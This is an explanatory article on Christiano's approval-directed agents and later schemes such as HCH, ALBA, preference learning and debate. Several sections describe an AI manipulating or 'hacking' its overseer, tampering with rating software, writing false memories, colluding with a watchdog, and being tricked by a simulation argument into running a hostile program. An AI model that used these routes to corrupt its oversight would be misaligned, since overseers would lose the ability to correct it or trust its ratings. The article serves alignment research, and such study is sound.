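# Paul Christiano's "Concrete approval-directed agents": a 2015 plan for building AI that acts as its overseer would approve

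## The idea Christiano started from: rate actions, not outcomes

*Concrete approval-directed agents* is a blog post that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote in about 2015. It describes a way to train an AI system on a person's ratings of its proposed actions, so that it learns to do what that person would approve of. Christiano had published the underlying idea in December 2014, in *Approval directed agents*. (The website Arbital keeps copies of both posts.) The earlier post was closer to a definition than a design. Christiano imagined an overseer who thought for hours about each of the AI's choices, but he was vague about how a programmer might turn the overseer's opinions into something a real system could learn from.

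The 2015 post fills that gap. Its procedure corresponds, in Christiano's words, to "some code we could literally write today". He thought this was rare among proposals for "AI control", his term for what most people now call alignment. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what their users want, and to keep doing it as the systems become more capable. He did not expect the code to perform well with the learning algorithms of the time.

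### Reward and episodes

The procedure assumes a good algorithm for reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. An agent observes its environment, acts, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* defines the agent's goal as maximizing the return, which in the simplest case is the sum of the rewards over a whole run: r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T. Nobody has to tell the agent which actions were good. For example, a chess program that gets 1 for a win and 0 otherwise can learn the value of a sacrifice on move 12 from the result on move 40.

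In the episodic version, which Christiano defines in *Problem: safe AI from episodic RL*, the learner interacts with an unknown environment in each episode and eventually receives one real-valued reward. He compares the learner's total payoff with that of a fixed way of behaving, such as a particular human's, and calls the difference "regret". A learner counts as human-level once it has had enough training to make up for that difference. He also assumes that the learner maximizes its reward in each episode independently, so it won't accept a lower reward in one episode to get a higher one later, for example by trying to make its rater more lenient.

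Christiano started from a good episodic reinforcement learner because, he argued, almost any algorithm that could act well in the real world would also do well at episodic reinforcement learning. Assuming one was therefore "almost a non-assumption". Such a learner is also an especially hard case for safety. He thought it could probably become very effective at gaining resources and influence, and nobody knew how to build one that would use them in a way its owners liked.

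### Arthur and Hugh

Most work on AI safety in 2014 took it that powerful AI would be goal-directed, meaning that it would choose actions for their expected effect on some goal, and asked how to give it a good one. Christiano asked whether it needed a goal at all. In the 2014 post an agent called Arthur works for a human called Hugh, the overseer. Arthur has a two-step rule for every decision:

1. Estimate the rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length.
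2. Take the action with the highest expected rating.

*Abstract approval-direction*, a follow-up that Taylor et al. (2016) date to 28 November 2015, states the contrast in symbols. A goal-directed agent has a utility function U, which scores outcomes, and picks the action with the highest expected U. Arthur has a function V(a), the extent to which Hugh would on reflection consider action *a* to be good, and picks the *a* with the highest V. Consequences still matter, because Hugh rates an action highly when he expects it to turn out well, but Arthur does not further optimize the outcome himself.

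Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker judge of the two limits how good the decisions can be. In chess, for example, Arthur makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good. Arthur won't play a brilliant move if Hugh wouldn't see the point of it even after long thought, or if Arthur can't recognize that Hugh would admire it.

The main reason for Hugh to use Arthur instead of doing the job himself is that Hugh's ratings are hypothetical. Arthur only predicts them, as well as it can. (When a commenter on Christiano's *Recent AI safety work* took Arthur for a near-perfect simulation of a person, Christiano answered that Arthur no more simulates Hugh than a goal-directed agent simulates the universe.) One Hugh can therefore oversee many Arthurs while doing something else, and the imagined Hugh can think for far longer than any real decision would allow, with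 powerful computers, assistants and the benefit of hindsight.

Hugh can also rate much smaller decisions. He might judge each choice of which line of play to examine next, rather than whole chess moves. If Arthur makes billions of such choices a second and each reflects careful thought, the whole system can play far better than Hugh. Arthur can also advise Hugh on his ratings, or oversee a more powerful successor, a suggestion that Christiano later developed into iterated amplification.

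Hugh has to be careful about how he rates actions. Suppose Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing, but believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Christiano advised that Hugh reward the action that was best given what Arthur knew, and punish wrongly crossing far more heavily than being too cautious.

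### What the approach was supposed to buy

Judging actions is much easier for an overseer than judging outcomes. To score a possible future properly, Hugh would have to evaluate a world that might last billions of years and be as strange to him as ours would be to the first farmers. To score an action, he needs to know what the AI knows, and Christiano thought that would be enough. In Christiano's example, one of two boxes contains a diamond. Hugh might be able to work out which one with enough reflection, but for the AI to choose sensibly, he only has to judge which box is more likely to contain the diamond given the AI's evidence and thinking time.

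Christiano claimed two further advantages in the 2014 post. The first is that few design choices are permanent. A goal-directed AI with the wrong goal, or with a bad theory of how to make decisions, may never fix the mistake on its own. Arthur will change its own design, or even its overseer, if Hugh would approve of the change.

The other is graceful failure. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur becomes careless and somebody notices, whereas an AI with a slightly wrong goal has a motive to hide the error. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early alignment researcher, doubted that approval-directed agents would fail so gently. The argument does depend on the example of an apathetic overseer. A hostile or tricked overseer could lead to worse failures, and Christiano listed cases of roughly that kind among the pitfalls.

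### Three ways to define approval

All of this assumes that "the rating Hugh would give" can be defined precisely enough for a machine to use. Christiano considered three cases, which differ in the kind of black box available to the programmer.

An approval-directed agent would be easy to build with a system that could assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. The programmer would ask the system how Hugh would rate action *a* from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. The program would do this for each action and take the one with the highest expected rating. To replace Hugh with a stronger overseer, the programmer would edit the question.

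The opposite extreme is a system that understands only exact mathematical statements of the form "algorithm A returns output y on input x". Its programmer needs a formal definition of what Hugh would approve of upon reflection. Christiano had sketched some definitions and was "pretty hesitant" about them, but he took comfort from being able to make any progress at all.

Christiano trusted learning from examples the least. In this version, the black box is a function learner, which sees labelled examples and predicts the label of a new one. At each time step T, Arthur takes the action with the highest expected value of approval_T(a), then records what its sensors show. Hugh may enter a rating for any action at any time, including actions Arthur never took. The weakness is that the set-up doesn't define approval. Arthur has to infer from past entries that it means whatever Hugh will enter later,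 and other interpretations can fit the same data. Someone other than Hugh might also get access to the keyboard, and Arthur might act on the fraudulent ratings as soon as it expected them to appear. Christiano wrote that he wouldn't want to use this version in a high-stakes situation, but it most resembles ordinary machine learning, so the 2015 post had to build on it.

### Would Arthur manipulate Hugh?

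Christiano claimed that Arthur "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments", even when learning from examples. Wei Dai, a long-time writer on decision theory and AI safety, objected in the comments. He thought Arthur looked much like a version of AIXI that plans only one step ahead. AIXI is a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that maximizes its future reward. Dai asked whether Arthur would show Hugh an argument that would convert him to an alien set of values and make him give Arthur top marks, if such an argument existed.

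Christiano's answer used two actions: NULL, which does nothing, and HACK, which corrupts Hugh. That makes four ratings. The numbers here are illustrative:

| | Rating of NULL | Rating of HACK |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh as he is | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Hugh after the hack | 0.2 | 1.0 |

A one-step reward maximizer predicts the rating it will receive for each action and chooses the action with the highest one. If it does nothing, an unhacked Hugh will rate NULL at 0.8. If it hacks Hugh, the hacked Hugh will rate HACK at 1.0, so it hacks him.

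Arthur makes a different comparison. It forms one estimate of which Hugh will be doing the rating, and uses that estimate for both actions. Write p for Arthur's probability that Hugh ends up hacked. Then:

- NULL has an expected rating of 0.8(1 − p) + 0.2p = 0.8 − 0.6p
- HACK has an expected rating of 0.1(1 − p) + 1.0p = 0.1 + 0.9p

HACK scores higher than NULL only if 1.5p is greater than 0.7, which means p must be above about 0.47. When p is 0.05, NULL scores 0.77 and HACK scores 0.145. The calculation depends on Hugh being able to rate actions that Arthur didn't take, because otherwise Arthur would have no evidence about the other cells of the table.

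But hacking is Arthur's own action, so p is partly Arthur's forecast of its own behaviour. If Arthur expects not to hack, p is low, Arthur prefers NULL, and the forecast turns out to be right. If p starts at 0.9, HACK wins by 0.91 to 0.26, Arthur hacks, and the forecast is right again. Christiano accepted that this self-fulfilling case remains and that lower-level parts of the agent would have to determine whether Arthur hacks. He relied more on making each action too small to contain a whole takeover and on defining approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action had *not* happened. Wei Dai's complaint that "no effort" was too strong seems right, since Christiano had shown only that Arthur lacks one particular incentive that a reward maximizer has.

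Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind later proved a version of that narrower claim in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). Their agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks for approval of the other, and learns only from that approval. If the action it carries out tampers with the approval process, it may inflate the score, but that score goes to the other action, so training doesn't favour tampering.

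Christiano had used a similar case in a note on the 2014 post. Suppose action X makes Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, while Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. If he would otherwise rate X 0.5 and Y 0.6, an ordinary learner gets 0.7 for X and 0.6 for Y, so it learns to do X. With decoupled approval, it learns to do Y. The proof only works if the corruption adds the same amount to every rating. The hack in the table adds 0.9 to one rating and subtracts 0.6 from the other, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

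### The change of mind about black-box search

In 2014 Christiano doubted that black-box search could produce an Arthur. In this kind of search, the designer tries many candidate agents, measures how they behave, and keeps the best without understanding how they work inside. Data on approval was scarce, and the designer would have no control over the agent's internal workings, which the search would presumably shape towards maximizing whatever measure of approval it used. An agent that won top ratings during the search might also pursue something else afterwards. Christiano compared this to humans, who don't reliably try to have as many descendants as they can, although evolution selected them for reproducing. He pointed out that goal-directed designs face much the same problems.

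A companion post, *Optimization and goals*, describes how training could make an approval-directed agent act as if it had a long-term goal, even though nobody gave it one. The agent has two parts. One picks the action that would win the most approval right now, given what is in memory. The other decides what to keep in memory, and because memories are only useful later, it has to be trained to maximize the sum of future ratings. If the agent controls a robot, what it remembers affects what it does, and a good enough learner will discover this. It might "remember" an instruction the user never gave, such as to write down some fact, because having the note will earn approval on many later occasions. In Christiano's extreme version, the agent falsely remembers a request to build another AI devoted to maximizing its future reward.

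By 2016 he had changed his mind. In a note added to the 2014 post, he wrote that powerful black-box search or gradient descent can probably produce approval-directed agents. Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, adjusts a network's internal numbers step by step to improve its score. His priority had become making that case work or finding out exactly what stood in the way.

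One change was that Hugh's reflection no longer had to be imaginary. If judging an action takes only what the AI knows, a real person with AI assistants might manage it within days, and the judgments can serve as training data. In *Steps towards safe AI from online learning*, Christiano assumes that a learner is available and uses it to answer questions, including "What should the AI do?" Hugh scores a fraction of the answers. Before scoring one, he can ask the same learner any sub-questions he likes, up to a fixed depth of recursion. Because he checks only occasionally, he can put far more effort into each check than the decision took.

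The 2015 post likewise starts from a powerful black-box learner, and has one learner propose actions while another decides which of them a human should see. It handles memory by treating writing something down or forgetting it as an action, which gets an approval score like any other. Christiano still listed the worry about what goes on inside the learner as a research topic, and suggested that people might one day train an agent's internal reasoning on approval as well as its actions.

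## The 2015 protocol, step by step, and what it depends on

The 2015 protocol uses two learning algorithms, which Christiano calls A and B. A, the proposer, outputs an action as a string of bits. B, the challenger, outputs 1 to object to that action or 0 to let it pass. A human overseer (the "operator" in this post) sometimes scores them from −1 to 1, and each learner aims for the highest score on its current output. Unscored outputs don't go into the labelled training data, so both learners in effect choose as if their outputs were certain to be scored.

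### The six steps

Each time the system has to act, it does the following:

1. A proposes an action. With probability 99%, the system carries it out and moves on to the next decision.
2. In the other 1% of cases, B decides whether to challenge the proposal. If it doesn't, the system carries out the action and B gets 0.
3. If B does challenge, the system notifies the overseer and asks her to score both the proposal and the challenge.
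4. She may start any number of additional approval-directed agents to help her. They follow the same six steps, except that every one of their proposals goes to B.
5. She gives A +1 or −1 depending on whether the proposal seems good, and B +1 or −1 depending on whether it was right to challenge.
6. The system drops the proposal without carrying it out, and asks A for a new one.

If B challenged a good proposal, A can simply make it again, and it will probably get through.

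Christiano's short summary of the scheme leaves out B and has the system send a small random share of actions straight to the overseer. With B, the overseer reviews only the proposals that B expects her to reject. But A then gets scores only on those proposals, so if B can't recognize some kind of bad action, A gets no direct correction for it.

Christiano calls step 4 critical. The overseer might not see what is wrong with a proposal from a system that knows more than she does, so she uses other agents as assistants to find possible faults and weigh them. She can also consult them before the procedure starts, for example about software bugs that A could use to undermine her evaluation. She oversees these assistants in the same way, with the help of yet more assistants. In *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, Christiano hopes that a weak agent can oversee a slightly smarter one by thinking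 for a long time, and that the smarter one can then help to oversee one that is smarter still. The assistants won't be much use until they have some training data, but the ratings they help to produce will improve as they do.

### Tampering with the score

Suppose A proposes to alter the rating software so that every proposal gets +1. If the system carries out this action, nobody scores it, and A gains nothing. If the overseer scores it, the system hasn't carried it out, so her software still works when she enters −1. An action therefore can't raise its own score by happening. The altered software would inflate later scores, but Christiano assumes a learner that maximizes each score separately, so A has no reason to aim for that. (It could still happen by accident, and would then spoil the training data.)

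But the overseer has to read the proposal, and A chooses what it contains. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano accepts that training will favour actions whose description distorts her judgment. A proposal might include a persuasive but false argument, or exploit a bug in the program that displays it. Dropping the action afterwards doesn't protect against this. Christiano reports that some safety researchers consider this a deal-breaker for any system that cares about a reward signal.

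### What the oversight costs

These numbers are illustrative, not Christiano's. Out of 10,000 proposals, about 100 reach B. If B challenges 30 of them, the overseer scores those 30 and the system carries out the other 9,970, including about 9,900 that B never saw.

B's rewards determine how cautious it is. If B assigns probability p to the overseer upholding a challenge, the expected reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 for challenging and 0 for not challenging, so B gains by challenging only when p is above one half. This is a poor rule for dangerous actions if the overseer upholds a challenge only when she finds a real fault, because B would not challenge a proposal with a 10% chance of containing a disastrous fault. But Christiano lets the overseer decide when a challenge was appropriate, and she could reward B for any challenge that was worth her time.

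The assistants can multiply her work. Say that each evaluation involves k proposals from assistants, and that B challenges each of these with probability q. Every such challenge needs an evaluation of its own, with its own assistants. One evaluation then leads to kq more on average, those lead to (kq)² more, and so on:

1 + kq + (kq)² + … = 1/(1 − kq)

When kq is 0.6, each challenge takes an expected total of 2.5 evaluations, so the 30 challenges in the example would take 75. When kq reaches 1, the expected total is unbounded. B sees every proposal that an assistant makes, and it challenged 30% of the proposals it saw in the example. At that rate, four assistant proposals per evaluation would give kq = 1.2. The scheme therefore needs either assistants whose proposals B rarely challenges or an overseer who seldom uses them.

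Christiano's *Steps towards safe AI from online learning* describes a way to avoid this. After the overseer scores an answer, the program randomly picks only one of the sub-questions he asked along the way and has him score its answer next. It repeats this down to a fixed depth. With a maximum depth of 10, a review takes at most 11 scores, however many sub-questions he asks.

### The 99% that nobody checks

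In *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano argues that a person can control a system while looking at very few of its decisions. He imagines a biased coin that sends perhaps 0.001% of them to a human. The system can't predict the coin, so for every decision it has to work out what the human would say if asked, and it acts on that prediction. As with Hugh and his many Arthurs, this lets one person oversee many machines. Christiano saw two reasons to keep some checks. Overseers get out of practice without them, and weaker systems need the training data. Many similar systems can share that data, so the burden on each one is small.

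This is a good argument that rare checks keep the amount of evaluation manageable, but these checks only teach A what to do and don't stop it from doing the wrong thing in the meantime. Christiano argues in *Handling adversarial errors* that some features of the real world will never appear in the training data, so nobody can stop training a learner and trust it from then on. The protocol also applies the same 99% to every action, reversible or not. A user could send all the dangerous actions to B, as step 4 does with the assistants' proposals, but would have to know which ones are dangerous, and B would have to do more evaluations.

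### The test of success

Christiano wanted the scheme to be scalable, meaning that it should keep working, with acceptable extra effort, as the learning algorithms improve. His test is that if people can automate a task X at cost c by any means, an approval-directed agent should be able to do X at a cost not much above c, and in a way that fits the overseer's preferences.

Christiano gives the example of designing a rocket. Suppose developers could train an AI to design one if a rocket were the best way for it to make as many paperclips as possible. They should then be able to use the same learning algorithm to get a rocket design without side effects or distortions that the overseer would be unhappy with. The agent doesn't have to do anything that an unrestricted system couldn't. But the test covers every task that people can automate, so the agent would fail if it couldn't do one important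 task, or could do it only at ten times the cost.

An agent that fits its overseer's preferences also accepts correction, which alignment researchers call corrigibility. *Abstract approval-direction* discusses Yudkowsky's example of an AI that considers taking its user's brain apart to learn what the user wants. The user wouldn't approve, so an approval-directed agent doesn't do it. Likewise, if the overseer rewards shutting down on request, the agent shuts down, even if it believes it could serve her better by staying on. Christiano admitted that we learn little from this about how a reasoner should doubt itself, because it leaves the problem to the human.

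### Explicability, efficacy and soundness

Christiano named three conditions that must hold for the scheme to pass the test. For each one he also specified what feedback is available, because otherwise the conditions are too easy to satisfy. For example, a person with an AI is, in a trivial sense, always as smart as the AI.

Explicability means that AI systems can justify their choices almost as well as they can make them. The explanation may take much longer than the choice, but it must be rigorous enough to distinguish correct actions from incorrect ones. The systems must be able to learn good behaviour from feedback on their explanations alone.

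Efficacy means that the overseer, with her assistants, can judge proposals as if she were as smart as the assistants. She gets no outside feedback on whether her judgments are right. She can train the assistants however she likes, but all the direction has to come from her own choices.

The overseer only needs to know what the AI knows, as in the example of the diamond and the two boxes. Her task would be hopeless if she had to know how every action would turn out. If she thinks for at least as long as the AI, with at least as much evidence, the AI does just as well predicting her opinion as predicting the facts. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano imagined her working for about a week with existing AI systems, and called it "a big open question" whether that would leave her well enough informed.

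Soundness means that A can't win approval by other means, such as finding actions that are ineffective but immune to criticism. The overseer can run the evaluation, see which attacks work, and fix the weaknesses, but she can't rely on this feedback for attacks so harmful that even a few successes would be unacceptable.

None of this is very demanding when the overseer can let the AI do the task and score the result. The overseer needs explanations when she can't tell whether the AI has succeeded, when the task takes years, or when a trial run would give the AI a chance to interfere with her evaluation. Christiano conceded that soundness and explicability overlap, since nobody can learn to explain things well from an evaluation that is easy to cheat, but he thought it helpful to treat them separately.

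An earlier version of the scheme had an extra safeguard for soundness: a slightly less intelligent "watchdog", C, would filter everything from A or B before the overseer saw it. Presumably, C wouldn't be clever enough to help with an attack. Christiano dropped the watchdog when he realized that A and B could implicitly communicate with C. Their output can give C ideas it couldn't have come up with itself, so its limitations don't guarantee that it won't help with an attack. B or another approval-directed agent might as well do the filtering. He added that his mistake "may serve as a bad omen of surprises to come".

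### Explaining a motor command

Christiano expected poor performance at first, partly because many AI systems can't explain their actions at all. He gives the example of a drone that learned to fly by reinforcement learning. Training it on how well it flies is much easier than building a system that can tell a person why a particular motor command was right. The protocol requires that explanation, which he called "a tall order".

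*Steps towards safe AI from online learning* gives a partial answer, which is to justify the process that produced an output instead of the output itself. A society of blind people couldn't check by looking whether a picture shows a horse, but a machine could argue that its model gives the right label on a large set of pictures of known content, that this picture is similar to them, and that the model outputs "horse". Similarly, a drone could defend a motor command by defending the training that produced it. Such arguments can fail for subtle reasons, and Christiano relied on a second AI to point these out. To follow the argument, the overseer would need help from an earlier version of the system, and as far as he knew nobody had studied that kind of bootstrapping.

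### Manipulation

As A gets more capable, it may find unintended ways to make the overseer express approval. Christiano distinguished between attacks she can recover from and attacks she can't. If A lies to her, B or another assistant can rebut the lie. A rebuttal won't help if A threatens her, or takes over her hardware so that it registers approval before she has consulted anyone.

The overseer's main protection is the experience and help she can draw on. Before she deals with A, she and her assistants have already dealt with many slightly weaker systems, and during the evaluation she can consult other systems as capable as A. Christiano said it was unclear how well this would work once the systems were much more intelligent than their users.

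The payoffs can also discourage manipulation. In *Steps towards safe AI from online learning*, Christiano suggests giving honest behaviour a nearly maximal score and detected manipulation a very low one. If honesty scores 0.9, successful manipulation 1 and failed manipulation −1, then manipulation has the higher expected score only if it succeeds more than 95% of the time. In the 2015 protocol, a good honest proposal already scores the full +1, so A gains nothing by manipulating the overseer when it has one. The danger is in tasks where A can't find such a proposal, which are likely to be the hardest.

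Another option is to train A to imitate what a human would do, rather than to maximize approval, so that it isn't searching for whatever gets the highest score. But it is hard to see how to use imitation where machines can outperform people, or can do a task only in a very inhuman way. Christiano listed this as another open problem.

### Learners that suspect they are in a simulation

Defining correct behaviour as what a person would say if asked creates a stranger difficulty, which Christiano explains in *Of simulations and inductive definitions*. In his example, an AI manages someone's computer and does whatever it predicts the user would do. It receives a message telling it to run a program, P. According to the message, P creates N copies of the AI in exactly its current state, and whenever a copy tries to consult the user, another program answers in the user's place and tells it to run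 P. The message also says there is a small probability, ε, that such an attack has already compromised the computer.

The real user would delete the message. But the AI has to predict the answer it would get itself, and a copy inside P would get the opposite answer. Suppose ε is 0.1% and N is 10,000. Even if the AI assumes it will ignore the message, it expects 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 simulated copies for every real one, so it puts the chance that it is simulated at 10/11, or 91%. If it then concludes that it will run P with probability 91%, the expected number of copies rises to about 9,100, and the chance that it is simulated rises to 99.99%. So it runs P on the user's real computer.

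An AI that pays no attention to simulations is immune to this, and Christiano thought training might produce this attitude, though not reliably. He also considered sharing corrections quickly among a million similar systems, so that each kind of attack would work only briefly. A more robust defence is a monitor that alerts the human whenever it sees even a 0.0001% chance that she would judge an action a critical failure. This works as long as the monitor assigns even a tiny probability to being in the real world. Under the 2015 payoffs, B is far less sensitive and stays silent if it is 99.99% sure that a simulated "user" would reject its challenge.

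Christiano couldn't rule the problem out, but he thought it probably wouldn't make the plan unworkable. It should affect even fairly weak reasoners, so he expected people to see evidence of it long before it could cause a catastrophe.

### Approving thoughts as well as actions

Christiano's most ambitious remedy for both manipulation and simulations was to build agents that think in ways the overseer would approve of. An agent looking for the action with the highest rating might search for unknown security holes in the rating software. If the overseer could see that search and disapprove of it, an agent that also sought approval for how it thinks wouldn't carry it out.

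*Abstract approval-direction* describes two ways to organize such an agent. In one, every internal decision is meant to produce a final action with a high V(a), where V(a) is again how good the overseer would consider action *a* on reflection. In the other, each internal decision i has its own approval function, Vᵢ, which ranks the options available at that point. Christiano preferred separate functions where they are feasible. For example, looking for a security hole might help the agent produce a high-scoring proposal, but the overseer would give the search itself a low Vᵢ.

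Ordinary training doesn't offer this kind of control. Gradient descent works backwards from the desired output, and Christiano suggested treating its adjustments as rough guesses about each Vᵢ. If the guesses are too rough, the network may in effect be optimizing only the final score. He didn't know how to apply a user's feedback to the internal steps, or how to prove anything about a whole system made of approval-directed parts. He also doubted that a neat theory had to exist.

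Christiano wasn't very worried about the design with a single V, because an agent whose reasoning goes wrong will mostly propose bad actions, and those get bad scores. But this depends on soundness, because a bad action can get a good score if the agent's reasoning has found a way to corrupt the scoring.

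## From the protocol to iterated amplification, 2016 to 2018

In the 2015 post, which is preserved on Arbital, Christiano predicted that getting the protocol to work would change it radically and probably leave it with nothing in common with the first version, like the ship of Theseus. Its mechanics changed roughly as he predicted. By the end of 2018, he and his colleagues had replaced or dropped the challenger, the scores of +1 and −1, and the rule that sends 1% of actions to review. They kept the idea behind step 4, in which a human judges an AI's work with help from agents she trains in the same way.

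### Humans who consult copies of themselves

Christiano described this recursion before the protocol, in December 2014. He suggested defining Hugh's approval of an action as the rating Hugh would give if Arthur asked him for one instead of acting. Hugh may consult Arthur before answering. Arthur's advice is itself a series of actions, so Hugh oversees those too, again with Arthur's help, and so on. The definition covers this infinite regress before Arthur has done anything.

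In January 2016 Christiano named an idealized version HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. In effect he can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. If each Hugh asked ten questions and the consultations went five levels deep, 111,111 Hughs would work on the original question. Christiano thought HCH had many problems, but he knew of no better way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely.

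Nobody can build a perfect copy of Hugh, so Christiano also defined versions that use real learning algorithms:

- HCHᴾ uses a prediction algorithm, P. It outputs P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ.
- max-HCHᴬ uses a reinforcement learner, A. It outputs whatever A produces when A tries to get the best evaluation from a human who has consulted max-HCHᴬ.

The 2015 protocol is essentially max-HCH with a challenger and random checks added. Neither max-HCH nor HCHᴾ can be more capable than the algorithm inside it. Christiano suspected that max-HCH could probably match its algorithm and that HCHᴾ probably couldn't. This makes sense because a predictor only reproduces what a human would say, while a reinforcement learner can find a good proposal that no human would have thought of. But it can also find a proposal that fools the human judging it. Christiano saw that a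 more guarded human would make the system safer but less capable, and he didn't know whether a prudent human could avoid that trade-off.

### Scoring the steps of a computation

On 21 February 2016 Christiano described approval-directed algorithm learning, which applies approval to the individual steps of a computation. The usual way to train a program that runs for many steps is to score its final output and reinforce the steps that led to a high score. In Christiano's version, the overseer scores each small step without looking at its results.

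She can only do this if she knows what the step means when the program takes it, so its meaning must not depend on later steps. Suppose a program is counting unread messages and writes "7" in a memory cell. (This example is not Christiano's.) If the cell always holds the number of unread messages so far, she can check whether 7 is right. If later steps determine what the cell is for, 7 might be a count or a code for deleting the messages, and she has no basis for a score.

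This requirement is hard to meet because neural networks normally develop their own internal codes, as training adjusts the part that writes a code together with the part that reads it. Christiano had already warned in the 2015 post that using gradient descent to optimize the agent's memory would compromise the memory's format. With fixed meanings, an overseer could catch a false memory like the one in *Optimization and goals* and give the step that writes it a low score.

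### ALBA

Two days later, Christiano published ALBA, a scheme that builds agents and overseers in turn. ALBA uses the letters A and B differently from the 2015 protocol. A(n) is an agent, and B(n) is an overseer instead of a challenger.

1. B(0) is a human.
2. B(0) rates the actions of a new agent, A(1), which learns from the ratings.
3. B(1) is A(1) with more time and an external memory, so that it can work through a problem in many steps.
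4. B(1) rates the actions of A(2), and the process continues in the same way.

Christiano later called step 3 amplification, which turns an agent into a slower but stronger system. The training in steps 2 and 4 is distillation, which produces a fast agent from a slower overseer's judgments. The human rates only A(1) directly, so every later agent depends on her values passing through the earlier steps intact.

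Two lemmas are supposed to guarantee this. According to the bootstrapping lemma, if A(n) is aligned, then B(n) is also aligned and is smarter than the next agent, A(n+1). According to the oversight lemma, an agent that learns from an aligned and smarter overseer is aligned. Applied alternately, starting from the human, the lemmas imply that every agent in the series is aligned.

The argument for the oversight lemma assumes that B, the smarter overseer, would notice anything wrong with A's action and give it a low score. Christiano acknowledged that this step fails, because A may notice something that B missed. For example, B might ask for an original story and A might copy one from an obscure magazine. B is the better critic but hasn't read the magazine, so it gives the story top marks. The overseer needs to know what the AI knows, and being smarter doesn't ensure that. Christiano called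 this the informed oversight problem.

Mistakes can also build up along the chain. Suppose A(n) gives a wrong answer 0.1% of the time, and B(n) calls it 100 times to solve a problem. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, B(n) fails with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. If A(n+1) learned to fail at that rate and B(n+1) called it 100 times, B(n+1) would almost never succeed. Asking three copies of A(n) on each call and taking the majority answer would cut the 9.5% to about 0.03% if the copies' errors were independent, but copies of one agent are likely to share their mistakes.

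Christiano also wrote ALBA as a program, *alba*, to be precise about how the system would work, and ran it with mocked-up AI capabilities. He called it theoretical for the time being and acknowledged a number of "deal-breaking problems".

### Comparing clips of behaviour

The first large experiment in this line of work left out the recursion altogether. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without giving them the score. Three processes ran at the same time:

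- The agent acted, and learned by reinforcement to get as much predicted reward as possible.
- A person watched pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one.
- A reward model, which is a neural network that predicts reward, learned to match the person's choices.

If the model assigns total rewards R₁ and R₂ to the two clips, it predicts that the person will choose the first with probability e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂). Totals of 3 and 2, for example, give 73%. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the choices people make.

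As in the 2015 protocol, a person reviews only a small part of what the agent does, and software selects that part. In the 2017 system, she reviews less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Instead of using a challenger, the system trains several reward models and shows her the pairs on which their predictions differ most. This method was crude, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

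With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the agents learned a good deal on most of the seven games and did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on Enduro, a driving game, but they never got past the first level of Qbert. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, to teach a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made score. Labelling one Atari run would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

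But the person judges whole stretches of behaviour after they have happened, and the agent maximizes its total predicted reward over time. This gives the agent a reason to act now for the sake of later reward, which the 2015 scores were designed to avoid. The person also works without assistants or explanations. She can still judge a backflip, because anyone can see whether the robot has landed on its feet. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about the case Christiano cared about most, in which the overseer can't tell good work from bad by watching it.

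It does support his view that the checks have to continue. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, the reward model learned only part of what mattered. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence.

### A rival instead of a challenger

The 2015 challenger can object to a proposal but can't explain its objection. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two agents argue against each other. Each agent answers a question, then they take turns making short statements, and a human judges which gave the most true and useful information. Exactly one agent wins, whereas the 2015 overseer could give both learners +1 if a proposal was good and still worth challenging. The same method can control actions, with one debate for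 each action.

In one example from Irving and colleagues, two agents advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this single line of argument, which the agents reach by looking for each other's weakest point, rather than weigh everything about both places. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treated as something to test.

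"AI safety via debate" (2018) used an analogy from complexity theory to show how much a weak judge might achieve. If the judge is a fast algorithm that checks one agent's answer, the system can solve problems in NP, the class whose solutions are easy to check. With two agents who debate perfectly, it can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

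For example, Alice states how many primes there are below 2³⁰ (about a billion) and how many are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob points to that half. She then splits that half in the same way. After 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The PSPACE result means that, in theory, the judge's limits needn't be what holds the system back, though Irving and colleagues didn't expect real learning algorithms to solve all of PSPACE.

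Their experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image, and it identified 59.4% of the digits correctly when the pixels were chosen at random. In the debate, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and each revealed three pixels. The honest player won 88.9% of the time. Its win rate fell to 74.4% when the dishonest player didn't have to commit to one false digit in advance.

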